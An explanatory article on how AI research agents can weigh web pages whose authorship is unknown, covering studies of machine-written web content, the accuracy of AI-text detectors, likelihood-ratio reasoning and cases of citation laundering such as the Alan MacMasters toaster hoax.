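# How AI Research Agents Should Weigh Web Sources When They Cannot Tell Who or What Wrote Them

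## What does a research agent know about the pages it reads?

A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs web searches, reads the results and writes a cited answer or report. Several companies sell research agents, and people use them to compare treatments, check suppliers and summarize research on disputed questions. Most of the facts in these reports come from web pages. Anyone can publish a web page, and since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone can have a machine write one. The value of a report therefore depends on how the agent weighs pages whose authors it usually cannot identify.

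Historians, reporters and intelligence analysts have long had methods for judging documents of doubtful origin, but they normally get to see the document itself, while a research agent sees much less.

### From question to report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its own system in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent plans the work from the user's question and then creates subagents, which search in parallel. Other research agents work in a broadly similar way.

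An agent begins each search with a query, which is shorter than the question. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its web search tool, the model searches for "claude shannon birth date" to find out when Claude Shannon was born. That query leaves out little, but a harder question loses more. If a 70-year-old asks whether a supplement is safe alongside a particular heart drug, the query may contain only the names of the two substances and the word "safe", leaving out the person's age. The wording also affects the results, because a query that contains a claim tends to bring up pages about that claim, whether or not it is true.

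The search engine returns a ranked list of results without explaining the ranking. Many tools include a snippet of two or three lines with each result, and the agent uses these snippets to decide which pages to open. In Anthropic's tool, each result contains an address, a title, a "page age" and the page's content, but no field for the author. Anthropic's newer documentation defines the page age as the date the site was last updated, so a 2015 article with a new footer can appear recent.

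When an agent opens a page, it usually gets extracted text, while a person who opens a newspaper's site sees the masthead, the byline and the box marked "Sponsored", and may remember that the paper once had to retract a story. Trafilatura, an extraction program that Dolezal, Alam and colleagues used in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), removes menus, headers and footers to isolate the main text. The "About us" link is lost with the footer, and a byline or advertising label can be lost too. If the extractor keeps only the visible words, a phrase such as "a new study found" loses its link. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, even before extraction only about 10 to 15 percent of pages in a large web crawl have a publication date field in their code.

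After reading, the subagent summarizes the pages for the lead agent. The software developer Simon Willison highlighted a line from Anthropic's post, "The essence of search is compression". *Anthropic Context Engineering*, an online guide to the company's methods, reports that a subagent may read tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and typically returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If it read 40,000 and returned 1,500, the lead agent would receive a summary about 4 percent as long as the original text, in the subagent's words. The lead agent would see a caveat from the ninth paragraph, or a remark that a figure came from a press release, only if the subagent included it.

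The lead agent combines these notes, orders more searches if it finds gaps, and writes the report. According to a summary of Anthropic's system by ZenML, a company that makes machine-learning tools, a separate citation agent then goes through the finished report and the documents to find where citations belong. A link added this way shows only that the page contains a matching passage. The claim may have originated elsewhere, and whoever or whatever wrote the page may have had no way of knowing whether it was true.

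An agent can recover much of what the pipeline drops by opening the "About us" page, searching for the author's name or following a link to the study. But each of these takes an extra step, and the basic loop of searching and summarizing does not require any of them.

### Three things the agent usually does not know

An agent that has a page's text still doesn't know three things. The first is page origin, meaning who or what wrote the text, whether a person, a machine or both. The second is where the claims came from. A factual statement should trace back to an original source, meaning the earliest source that had its own access to the fact, such as a measurement, a record or a witness. The third is why the page was published, which might be to inform, to sell, to fill space around advertisements, or to get a falsehood into the answers of AI systems.

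An agent should not infer one of these from another, for example by assuming that a machine-written page is unsourced and probably spam. In an invented case, an agent wants to know whether a town's tap water exceeds the legal limit for lead, and it finds three pages.

- The water utility has posted a notice because the law obliges it to. A chatbot wrote the text from the laboratory's table of results.
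- A retired teacher writes on her blog that the water is over the limit. She wrote every word herself and has nothing to sell. She got the figure from a neighborhood forum, where nobody remembers its origin.
- A shop that sells water filters has an article by a freelance writer. He copied his figures correctly from the laboratory's table and put the most alarming sample at the top.

An agent that prefers human authors will reject the utility's notice, even though the utility has the best access to the fact. An agent that looks for pages with no commercial motive may choose the blog, the only one of the three pages that can't be traced to a measurement. The filter shop's page has a human author and a good original source but a commercial motive, so an agent could reasonably use its numbers and ignore its emphasis.

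### How far should one page move a belief?

The standard tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

> likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the claim after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, times the likelihood ratio.

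Suppose the agent starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a claim is true, a probability of 20 percent. It then finds a page that asserts the claim, and judges that its search would turn up such a page 60 percent of the time if the claim were true and 15 percent of the time if it were false. The ratio of these is 60/15 = 4. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives 1/4 × 4 = 1, so the odds are now even and the probability is 50 percent. If the page had been equally likely to turn up in both cases, the ratio would have been 1 and the odds would have stayed at 1 to 4, no matter how confident the writing sounded.

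The hardest part of the ratio to estimate is the denominator, which is the probability that the page would exist and reach the agent if the claim were false. The teacher's blog could easily repeat a false claim, since forum rumors circulate whether or not they are true, so its ratio is not far above 1. If the utility's notice admitted a breach of the limit, that would be hard to explain without a breach, so the ratio would be high. A notice of clean results deserves a lower ratio, because a careless or dishonest utility might publish the same thing. The agent's own query also affects the ratio. If the agent searched for the claim's exact words, it would probably have found some page asserting them whether or not the claim was true.

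Page origin and the other two unknowns matter in this scheme only to the extent that they change one of the two probabilities. An agent that doesn't know them has to use averages over all the pages that look like the one it is reading. Researchers have started to measure those averages for page origin.

### How much of the web is machine-written?

Four groups published estimates of how much web text is written with AI between April and October 2026. Dolezal and colleagues sampled English pages newly archived by the Internet Archive in each month from August 2022 to May 2025. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers 55,400 English articles and listicles. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots by Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public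 web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample, with 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages from 2019 to August 2026.

| Study | Pages in the count | Period | Share with machine-written text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | July 2026 | 35% |
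| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages of any age | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles | early 2026 | 49.9% |

Much of the spread comes from the age of the pages, because many pages on the web predate ChatGPT and so cannot be its work. Restricting the Pew sample to pages dated after ChatGPT's launch raises the figure from 10 percent to 35 percent. But this higher figure covers only dated pages, which Pew Research Center warns are not a random subset of the web.

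The measured share of machine-written text also depends on the kind of page sampled. Graphite counted only pages that had article markup, at least 100 words and a publication date, and that its own classifier recognized as articles or listicles. Companies produce these formats in bulk to attract search traffic, so it is unsurprising that the share is highest there. Dolezal and colleagues sampled one address per host, according to Visokay and colleagues, which gives a dog-walking service the same weight as a university. Small sites hold more machine text. When Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by how many important sites link to them, they found machine text on 11.6 percent of pages in the most central group and 27.5 percent in the least central.

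Studies also define AI writing differently. Graphite counted an article only if most of it looked like AI or AI-assisted text. Dolezal and colleagues judged each page by its longest paragraph and counted AI-assisted writing, and Pew counted any page that scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine). None of these cut-offs cleanly separates human from AI writing. Axios pointed out about Graphite's figures, in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, that a person may use AI to outline, draft, rewrite or edit a piece.

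Visokay and colleagues also corrected for the detectors' mistakes, which matters more than it may seem. If a detector flags a share *r* of pages, catches a share *s* of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the human ones, then the true share *p* satisfies

> r = ps + (1 − p)f, and so p = (r − f) / (s − f)

To find *f*, they ran their detectors on crawls from before 2022, where nearly every flag must be a false alarm. To find *s*, they used text that researchers had generated with AI. Their full model uses two detectors and lets the error rates vary with language and, for false alarms, with the kind of page. Their English figures for the main detector are roughly *s* = 0.725 and *f* = 0.045. With these figures, the simple version puts the true share at about 33 percent if the detector flags 27 percent of a set of pages.

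This correction does not fully explain why Pew's figure is 10 percent of English pages in July and Visokay and colleagues' is 32.8 percent in August, when both drew on the same archive. The second team also dropped every page with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42 percent of the archive. Even if Pew's sample had the same share of these short pages and the detector flagged none of them, removing them would raise 10 percent to only 17, and dividing by 0.725 to account for missed text would give 24. The rest of the gap may come from how each team set the detector. Both used the same open model from the company Pangram, but it flagged about 1 percent of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT and 4.5 percent of the English-only control pages in the other study. Pew evidently used a stricter setting, which would miss more AI-written text.

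The two studies differ even more, in relative terms, on official and academic sites. Pew found signs of AI on about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages in 2026, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 6.1 percent for .edu and 5.8 percent for .gov. Pew's .gov figure represents about five pages out of 669, so little should be concluded from its exact value. Both studies found much lower rates on these sites than on .com sites, where Pew's figure is 9.4 percent and Visokay and colleagues' is 29.5 percent.

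Visokay and colleagues seem to disagree with Graphite about the trend, but both can be right. Graphite's estimate of the AI-written share of new pages has stayed near half since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI-written share of the whole web has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. If AI writes a constant half of new pages, its share of all pages keeps rising toward half as new pages accumulate. That would not by itself make the rise speed up, so something else is probably going on, perhaps growth in the shop and company pages that Graphite left out, or owners rewriting old pages with AI.

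An agent that knows only that a page is in English and has a few paragraphs of text can reasonably start by assuming a one in three chance that a machine wrote or edited it. That estimate rises to about one in two for a recent listicle and falls to well under one in ten for a university or government page.

### What AI search engines cite

An agent does not read the web at random, so the share of AI-written pages among those that AI systems use could be quite different. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured this share for four AI search engines (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity). They took 712 questions about health, politics and the environment that real users had asked such systems. They entered each question through the engines' ordinary web interfaces and collected every source cited in the answers, which gave 26,266 distinct addresses. They could extract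 text from 73 percent (the rest included PDFs, videos and pages that had disappeared) and ran it through a Pangram detector.

The detector classed about 16 percent of the readable sources as machine-written, ranging from 7.3 percent of ChatGPT's sources to 27.8 percent of Copilot's. Allaham and Diakopoulos treat the overall figure as a lower bound, because the detector had missed nearly a third of the articles they collected from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. The difference between 16 percent and the 32.8 percent for English pages is not good evidence that the engines filter out machine text. Only the 32.8 percent figure allows for missed text, and questions about health and politics lead to a different part of the web than a random crawl.

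Most of the sources that the detector flagged as machine-written were on sites with little reputation for an agent to go on. The 25 most cited domains received 23.8 percent of all citations but accounted for only 2.9 percent of the flagged sources. The rest were spread across many less-cited sites, and 59 percent of all cited domains appeared just once. One of the sites with the most flagged pages was factually.co, which admits on its homepage that "Accuracy is hard." It describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool," so an engine that cites it is relying on another AI system's reading of the web.

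A well-known domain doesn't reliably show who wrote a page either. Most of the flagged pages on government sites came from earth.gov and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers at the US National Institutes of Health. The archive's address ends in .gov, but outside researchers write the papers. Labels don't help much. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages by hand and found no statement that AI had been used.

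With so few labels to count, all of these estimates rest on detectors, and the detectors are not independent of one another. All five studies use Pangram's models, and the figures from Pew, from Dolezal and colleagues and from the audit of search engines rely on Pangram alone. Bestvater and colleagues say their 35 percent is in line with other work and link to the study by Dolezal and colleagues, which also found 35 percent. But the two figures describe different kinds of page, a year apart, and come from related software, so the match is weaker support than it looks. Graphite provides better support for the general rise because its other two detectors, GPTZero and Copyleaks, come from different companies and showed a similar trend.

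## Can an agent tell that a machine wrote a page, and should it care?

A machine-text detector takes a passage and returns a score or label for whether a language model wrote it. The best detectors now almost never flag human writing, and they catch nearly all text that a model writes from a plain instruction. They do much worse when somebody has edited or disguised the text. Even when a detector is right, the agent learns only whether a model wrote the page, and it still has to work out what that implies, if anything, about whether the page is true.

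### How detectors work

The simplest detectors use a statistical test. A language model gives every possible next word a probability based on the words before it, and when it writes, it mostly picks words with high probabilities. A detector can run a passage through a language model of its own and average the results:

> average log-likelihood = (1/n) × [log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + … + log P(word n | words 1 to n−1)]

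A high average suggests machine text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector of this kind that scores text with the open model LLaMA-3-8B.

Predictable wording is not a reliable sign of machine writing, because people also write predictably, for example in legal notices, and a model writing about an odd subject will use unlikely words. Binoculars, an open-source detector, allows for this by using two language models. It measures how unlikely the passage is according to one model, then divides that by how unlikely one model's predictions are according to the other at the same points in the text. An odd subject raises both numbers, so a low ratio still points to a machine.

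A trained classifier instead learns from examples of human and machine writing. The company Pangram trains its detector on human passages and on machine passages that closely match them, so that the detector can't tell them apart by subject matter alone. Pangram then looks for human passages that the detector wrongly flags and retrains it on those. Neither method needs help from the company whose model wrote the text, unlike a watermark, a hidden pattern which that company has to add.

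Outsiders can't always tell which method a commercial detector uses. Epoch AI, a research group, says GPTZero relies on how surprising the words are and how much that surprise varies, while Saha and colleagues describe it as a neural classifier.

A newer option is to ask a general-purpose model. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 36,427 documents, one at a time and without web access, and asked who wrote the prose. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 percent of the fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents in English, while Pangram flagged none. One coauthor works for Pangram, which has little to gain from the finding that a chatbot can match its product.

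A research agent built on a model of this class can therefore detect machine prose itself as it reads. An agent that leaves the reading to a cheaper model would do worse. One such model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the human documents and missed about 17 percent of the documents containing machine prose.

Models that explain their verdicts sometimes cite dates as evidence. In about one in ten explanations for human text, Claude Opus 5.5 argued from a date in the text that it must predate language models. When it used that argument on human drafts that AI had rewritten, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80 to 35 percent. Changing every year in 190 dated documents to 2026 altered almost none of the verdicts, so dates probably don't decide many cases. But that test did not include new machine-written pages with old dates, which a spammer might produce.

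### How often detectors are wrong

Two studies from 2026 ran Pangram and GPTZero on very different material. Epoch AI used 495 passages by 99 established authors, all from before ChatGPT. It also had three leading models write passages on matched topics, once from a short prompt and once after reading five passages by an author whose style they had to imitate.

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash polish the published abstracts of academic papers or write new ones from the articles. They then ran the results through Undetectable AI, a tool for evading detectors. The table gives their figures for abstracts published in 2013–15, before a chatbot could have written or edited them.

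| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human passages | 0% | 0% | Epoch AI |
| AI text from a short prompt | 100% | 99% | Epoch AI |
| AI text in a given author's style | 90% | 89% | Epoch AI |
| Human abstracts | 0% | 0% | Karr and colleagues |
| Human abstracts after AI polishing | 64% | 38% | Karr and colleagues |
| New abstracts that AI wrote from the articles | 97% | 84% | Karr and colleagues |
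| All the AI versions after disguising | 1.5% | 4% | Karr and colleagues |

The imitation figure obscures how much worse Pangram did on scientific writing, which matters for research. It missed 25 percent of the imitated scientific writing, including 16 of the 33 passages by Gemini, but only 1 percent of the imitated fiction.

The row for AI polishing is harder to read as an error rate because a machine did change those texts. The prompt asked for better prose that sounded more human, which goes beyond fixing grammar. Whether a flag is correct depends on what the detector's user wants to know.

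*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports a much better result for Pangram against another disguising tool, StealthGPT. Pangram still caught most of the disguised text, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since the disguising tools differ and the tests are a year apart. But an author who wants to avoid detection needs only one tool that works, and can check the output against the detector before publishing it. Open detectors offer even less protection. Tufts, Zhao and Li evaded several of them with moderate effort in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*.

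Jabarian and Imas also tested passages of under 50 words. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5 percent of the human passages in any genre and usually missed few of the machine ones. At worst, it missed 22 percent of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4, though this was probably two passages out of nine. Statistical tests do worse on short text because they have few words to average over. Dolezal and colleagues found that on passages of one to ten words, Binoculars caught 62 percent of machine text and flagged 35 percent of human text. An agent should therefore not run a detector on the two or three lines a search engine shows with each result.

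A detector can raise more false alarms on ordinary web pages than on a benchmark. Visokay and colleagues set the open version of Pangram so that it flagged 1 percent of the human text in a benchmark. On web pages from before 2022, it wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages and 28.5 percent of the pages that mix English with another language. These false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period. Anyone who builds a detector into an agent should measure its false alarms on old web pages, whatever rate the vendor reports.

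On a multilingual test set with machine text from 2023-era models, Pangram 4 caught 71 percent of the machine text, the open Pangram model 36 percent and Binoculars 15 percent. Dolezal and colleagues had earlier found that Pangram made no errors on passages of more than 50 words in five languages, so a detector's measured accuracy depends heavily on the choice of test texts.

Translation also makes it harder to define machine writing. If software translates a person's Polish article into English, the result is machine-generated text that makes a person's claims. Recent studies mostly avoid this case. Karr and colleagues did not test translation, and Desai and colleagues left 2,002 human documents out of their false-alarm test, including all the non-English ones, because they suspected that machine translation had affected some of them.

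In the newest evidence, two detectors rarely mistook the plain English of non-native speakers for machine text, an error early detectors had a reputation for. The human documents that Desai and colleagues collected include 657 essays by English learners. Pangram flagged none of them, and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged at most one, since it flagged only one document in the whole English set. The learners wrote these essays unaided, though. If a learner asks a chatbot to fix the English, detectors will often flag the result, as they did the polished abstracts.

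A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Pangram 4 missed 36 percent of the machine texts that the open Pangram model missed, but only 4 percent of those that the open model caught. The open model and Binoculars make a better pair, at least on human text. Of 1.77 million old pages in English, both detectors flagged the same 5,278, close to the 5,422 that Visokay and colleagues would expect if the false alarms were unrelated.

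Results also depend on which of a detector's labels count as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-alarm rates for both GPTZero and Pangram when only a plain "AI" label counts. GPTZero's rate rises about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence labels count too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) counted GPTZero's "mixed" labels as AI. The two detectors disagreed on 118 of 1,000 articles, and only Pangram flagged 108 of those.

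### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of machine text and wrongly flags 1 percent of human text. The chance that a flagged page is machine-written still depends on how common machine text is among pages of that kind.

If 35 percent of 10,000 pages are machine-written, roughly the share among recent English pages, the detector would flag 3,325 of the 3,500 machine pages and 65 of the 6,500 human ones, so 98 percent of its flags would be right. If the share is 1 percent, which is Pew's figure for university and government sites, the detector would flag 95 of the 100 machine pages and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so only 49 percent of its flags would be right.

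The flag has a likelihood ratio of 95 (95/1) in both groups, so it multiplies the starting odds by 95. Those odds are 35 to 65 in one group and 1 to 99 in the other.

The table repeats the calculation for a weaker detector, using the error rates that Visokay and colleagues estimated for the open Pangram model on English pages. It also adds a middle row for a machine-written share of about 6 percent, which is their estimate for university and government pages.

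| Machine-written share of such pages | Flag is right (catches 95%, wrongly flags 1%) | Flag is right (catches 72.5%, wrongly flags 4.5%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | 98% | 90% |
| 6% | 86% | 51% |
| 1% | 49% | 14% |

The Pew data contain a real case of the same problem. The detector that Bestvater and colleagues used flagged about 0.5 percent of .edu pages in crawls from 2021 and 2022, nearly all made before ChatGPT's release. In 2026 it flagged 1.03 percent. If its false-alarm rate has not changed, about half of the .edu pages it flagged in 2026 were false alarms.

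A clean result is also evidence. With the better detector, it lowers the chance that a page is machine-written from 35 percent to under 3 percent, assuming nobody has disguised the text. If the detector catches only 4 percent of the machine-written pages, as GPTZero did after the disguising tool was used, a clean result lowers the chance only to 34 percent. So a clean result is the weakest evidence on pages where somebody has a reason to deceive.

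### Is a machine-written page less likely to be true?

One position is that page origin is irrelevant once the agent knows the page's evidence and its publisher's track record:

> P(claim | evidence, track record, machine) = P(claim | evidence, track record, human)

A figure that matches the official table is correct whether a person or a machine wrote it. If a publisher's last hundred articles proved accurate, it has earned some trust regardless of the tools it used. Allaham and Diakopoulos worry about AI search engines citing machine-generated text, but they accept that such text is not necessarily low quality.

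The opposing position is that agents should trust machine text less by default, because nobody witnessed what it describes, nobody is accountable for it, and fabrication takes little effort. Some of these reasons are stronger than others.

A machine-written page may have no witness behind it, which matters most for firsthand accounts. A person who writes that a hotel had bedbugs may have slept there. If a model produces the same sentence and no person supplied the detail, the sentence is not evidence about the hotel. The lack of a witness matters much less for an article on the causes of the First World War, since a human author wouldn't have been there either.

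Whether anyone is accountable for a page depends on who publishes it, not on whether a machine wrote it. A hospital that posts a leaflet drafted by a chatbot is still responsible for what it tells patients, while an anonymous person on a forum is accountable for very little.

A detailed history of a small company used to take somebody a day to write, and few people would spend a day inventing one. A chatbot can write one in a minute, so such a page is now more likely to exist even if the history is false. This raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio and brings the ratio closer to 1. The same applies to pages that no detector flags, because detectors can miss disguised machine text.

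Models may also differ in how readily they make things up. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write news articles given only a topic and a length, then asked other models to guess which company's model wrote each one. In their explanations, the guessing models described Gemini as inventing named sources and quotes, and OpenAI's GPT as pointing out gaps in the evidence. If these descriptions are accurate, reducing trust in all machine-written text by the same amount is imprecise.

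The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The argument that machine authorship is irrelevant applies to pages whose evidence the agent has checked, while the argument for discounting machine-written pages is strongest for pages it hasn't checked. Three examples show where each position goes wrong.

**A machine summary of a real dataset.** Suppose a site automatically turns a health ministry's table of hospital waiting times into short articles. As with the water utility's notice, the facts come from official records rather than a witness, so if the numbers match the table, the agent has no reason to trust them less. But it should be careful with a sentence such as "waits fell because of new funding", because a table of waiting times can't show why they fell.

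In 1917 the American journalist H. L. Mencken published an invented history of the bathtub in the *New York Evening Mail*, and other writers repeated it as fact for years. A perfect detector of machine-written text would have classed it as human. The article also had a named author and appeared in an established newspaper, so it would probably have passed a check of the publisher's track record. An agent could have caught the hoax only by looking for Mencken's sources.

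Suppose a nurse who is not fluent in English describes what she saw on her ward and has a chatbot polish the text. A detector may well flag the page, but an agent would be wrong to trust it less by default, because the nurse witnessed the events and answers for her account, and nobody fabricated anything.

For a case like the nurse's, it's more useful to ask who supplied the content. Desai and colleagues tested models on this too. On documents where a person had the ideas and AI wrote or edited the prose, the three best models in the full test attributed the ideas to a human 97 to 98 percent of the time, but labeled the prose correctly only 81 to 83 percent of the time. This ability is limited as evidence of truth because one cue that points to human ideas is precise factual detail, and a person can give a chatbot precise details that are false.

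Editing can also change what a text claims, for instance by turning "several patients" into "many patients". Karr and colleagues did not check whether their rewritten abstracts kept the original scientific meaning. If an agent can find the unedited version, it should read that instead.

This suggests that an agent should discount a claim only when nothing beyond the page supports it, and should drop the discount once it has traced the claim to an original source. The size of the discount should depend on how much more often unsupported claims are wrong in machine text than in human text.

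### Has machine text made the web less accurate?

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether false statements became more common as machine text spread. They used GPT-4o-mini to extract up to five checkable claims from each sampled page. Fifty people recruited online then searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. For each of the 33 months in the sample, the researchers compared the share of refuted claims with the amount of AI text that Pangram detected.

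The researchers found no significant correlation between the amount of AI text in a month and that month's error rate (−0.19, p = 0.27). If anything, error rates were slightly lower in months with more AI text. Most of the US adults they surveyed had expected the opposite.

This is some evidence against a flood of machine-written falsehoods, but it can't show that machine pages are as accurate as human ones, because the test compared months and many things about the web change from month to month. The same researchers compared the tone of AI pages directly with that of other pages, and the AI pages scored about twice as high for positive sentiment (0.70 against 0.34), which matters for an agent that reads product reviews. A direct comparison of accuracy would have told us much more.

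The sample was also small. Each checker handled five pages, with some overlap between checkers. If the pages were spread evenly, that leaves six or seven a month, with at most about 35 claims in total. If 10 percent of claims are false, chance alone would move a month's error rate by around 5 percentage points. If 20 percent of claims on machine pages were false, against 10 percent on human pages, the overall error rate would rise only from 10 to 13.5 percent as machine text grew from nothing to 35 percent of new pages. By a rough calculation, a test of this size would miss that rise about four times in five. It would probably have detected an increase if half of all claims on machine pages were false.

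The scoring could hide errors too. Only refuted claims counted as false, so an invented customer or a made-up quote would usually be marked "not enough evidence". The checkers took 41 minutes on average for up to 25 claims, which is less than two minutes per claim for a full set of 25. So the study gives little reason to discount machine text heavily, but it doesn't rule out a moderate discount.

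### Do models favor machine-written text?

An agent might also give machine text extra weight without anyone intending it. Desai and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that language models recognize their own output and favor it. Current models can recognize machine text. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, named the right company for 98 percent of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That doesn't show that it trusts those texts more, and a model could prefer its own writing without believing the claims in it.

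A search engine could introduce a similar bias before the agent reads anything. If its ranking model favors predictable wording, which statistical detectors treat as a sign of machine text, it will tend to favor machine text. A machine rewrite could then outrank the original article, and the agent might never see the original. The audit of AI search engines by Allaham and Diakopoulos can't show whether this happens, because they examined only the pages the engines cited.

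Labels could matter as well as wording. In *Equally Credible?*, Ptaszek and Metzger (2026) showed people news articles and social media posts labeled as written by a human or an AI. Participants found the content about equally credible under either label, with a slight preference for human-labeled social media posts. The experiment tested people, so it doesn't show how a model reacts to a byline. Developers could test that by giving an agent the same text under different author labels. They could test the effect of wording separately by giving it the same facts in human and machine wording.

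## How does an unsupported claim come to look well cited?

A reader who can't judge an author often looks at the citations instead, and a research agent can do the same. But a claim that nobody ever checked can still collect many citations. In citation laundering, an unsupported claim gains apparent support as pages and papers cite one another, which can happen without anyone lying.

### How a loop forms

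In an invented example, a volunteer writes in an online encyclopedia in 2019 that a town's footbridge opened in 1911. She is working from memory and cites no source. In 2020 a travel blogger copies the date, and in 2021 a regional newspaper takes it from the blog for a feature on the bridge. A second volunteer then notices that the date has no source, searches for one, and cites the newspaper in a footnote.

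| Step | What a reader finds | How a reader could discover the missing support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The encyclopedia gives the date | A date with no source | By looking at the page |
| The blogger repeats it | A date on a personal site | By asking where the blogger got it |
| The newspaper repeats it | A date in a respected outlet | By finding the blog, if the reporter named it |
| The encyclopedia cites the newspaper | A date with a good footnote | By checking whether the date was there before the newspaper printed it |

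The second volunteer was trying to improve the article but hid the only visible sign of trouble. After that, the best evidence of the loop is the article's history. Readers can check it on Wikipedia, which keeps earlier versions, but many other sites overwrite theirs. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this kind of loop "citogenesis" in his webcomic *xkcd* in November 2011.

Such loops can be hard to undo even when the original source is available. Casio introduced its F-91W watch in June 1989. In 2009 someone entered 1991 as the release year on Wikipedia, and in 2011 a BBC article gave the same wrong year. People who checked primary sources repeatedly found 1989. But because the BBC is usually reliable, editors had difficulty removing the wrong year until 2019, when the American TV station KSNV covered the mistake and gave them a report to cite. An agent that always ranks a respected news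 outlet above a manufacturer's own records would make the same error.

### The man who did not invent the toaster

The BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, from November 2022, describes a longer loop. On February 6, 2012, a university lecturer warned a class not to rely on Wikipedia and mentioned a friend who had named himself there as the inventor of the toaster. During the lecture, a student named Alex replaced the friend's name on the page with that of his classmate Alan MacMasters, who was sitting next to him, and wrote that MacMasters had invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893.

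Before long, the *Daily Mirror* included MacMasters's toaster in a list of life-changing British inventions. In February 2013 Alex created a separate Wikipedia article about the inventor, illustrated with a photograph of himself that he had edited to look Victorian. Over the years he added more details, including a role in developing the lighting of the London Underground. When news outlets repeated these details, he cited the outlets in the article.

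More than a dozen books eventually named MacMasters as the inventor of the toaster. The Scottish government's Brand Scotland website listed it as an example of Scottish innovation, and in 2018 the Bank of England put MacMasters on a list of 989 people eligible to appear on the £50 note.

In July 2022 a 15-year-old in Kent posted on Reddit that the inventor's photograph looked edited. He had no idea that the inventor was fictional. His post spread to a forum that scrutinizes Wikipedia, and Wikipedia editors nominated the article for deletion in less than a day. The photograph led to the hoax's discovery after the footnotes had failed to reveal it for a decade.

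Until the *Mirror* published its list, nothing outside Wikipedia could have supported the claim, because Alex had made it up. After that, the footnotes led to real articles by real publishers. Checking documents from before February 2012 would still have worked at any time, because a man who invented the toaster in 1893 should have left some trace in them. When the BBC's reporter asked museum curators and toaster collectors, several sources pointed to a 1909 patent application by Frank Shailor, for General Electric, as the first for a commercially successful toaster.

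### How citations built up a medical belief

Laundering in the scientific literature can be harder to spot, because the cited papers may contain real data. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that patients' muscle fibers produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibers. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

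Of the ten most important papers with original data, four supported the claim and six weakened or refuted it. The four supporting papers all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the other six came from independent laboratories. Of the 35 patients they covered, 28 had no affected muscle fibers and the other seven had five or fewer, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibers.

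The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten papers. The laboratory that produced them had also written two of the critical papers, and other authors neglected those too. So the bias seems to have been against the critical findings rather than against a rival group.

Most of the growth came from papers with no data on the question. Greenberg counted citation paths, chains in which each paper cites the next. Paths multiply much faster than citations because a paper that cites a review also adds a path through every paper the review cites. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths by 2007. Four review papers by one research group lay on 95 percent of all paths.

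The wording also changed as papers cited one another. One original paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it in stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 27 papers that made this claim about timing as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact. Nine of the 37 citations they gave for it were to papers that contained no statement about timing.

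In another case, a paper reported none of the proteins in three of five patients and only a "few fibers" containing them in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the belief, and within ten years these citations had grown into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

Anyone who opened the cited papers could have caught the altered claims. The neglected papers were easier to miss, because a reader who followed the citations back would have found genuine experiments and might reasonably have stopped there. When Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited the critical papers available at the time, five of the six neglected papers ranked among its authorities.

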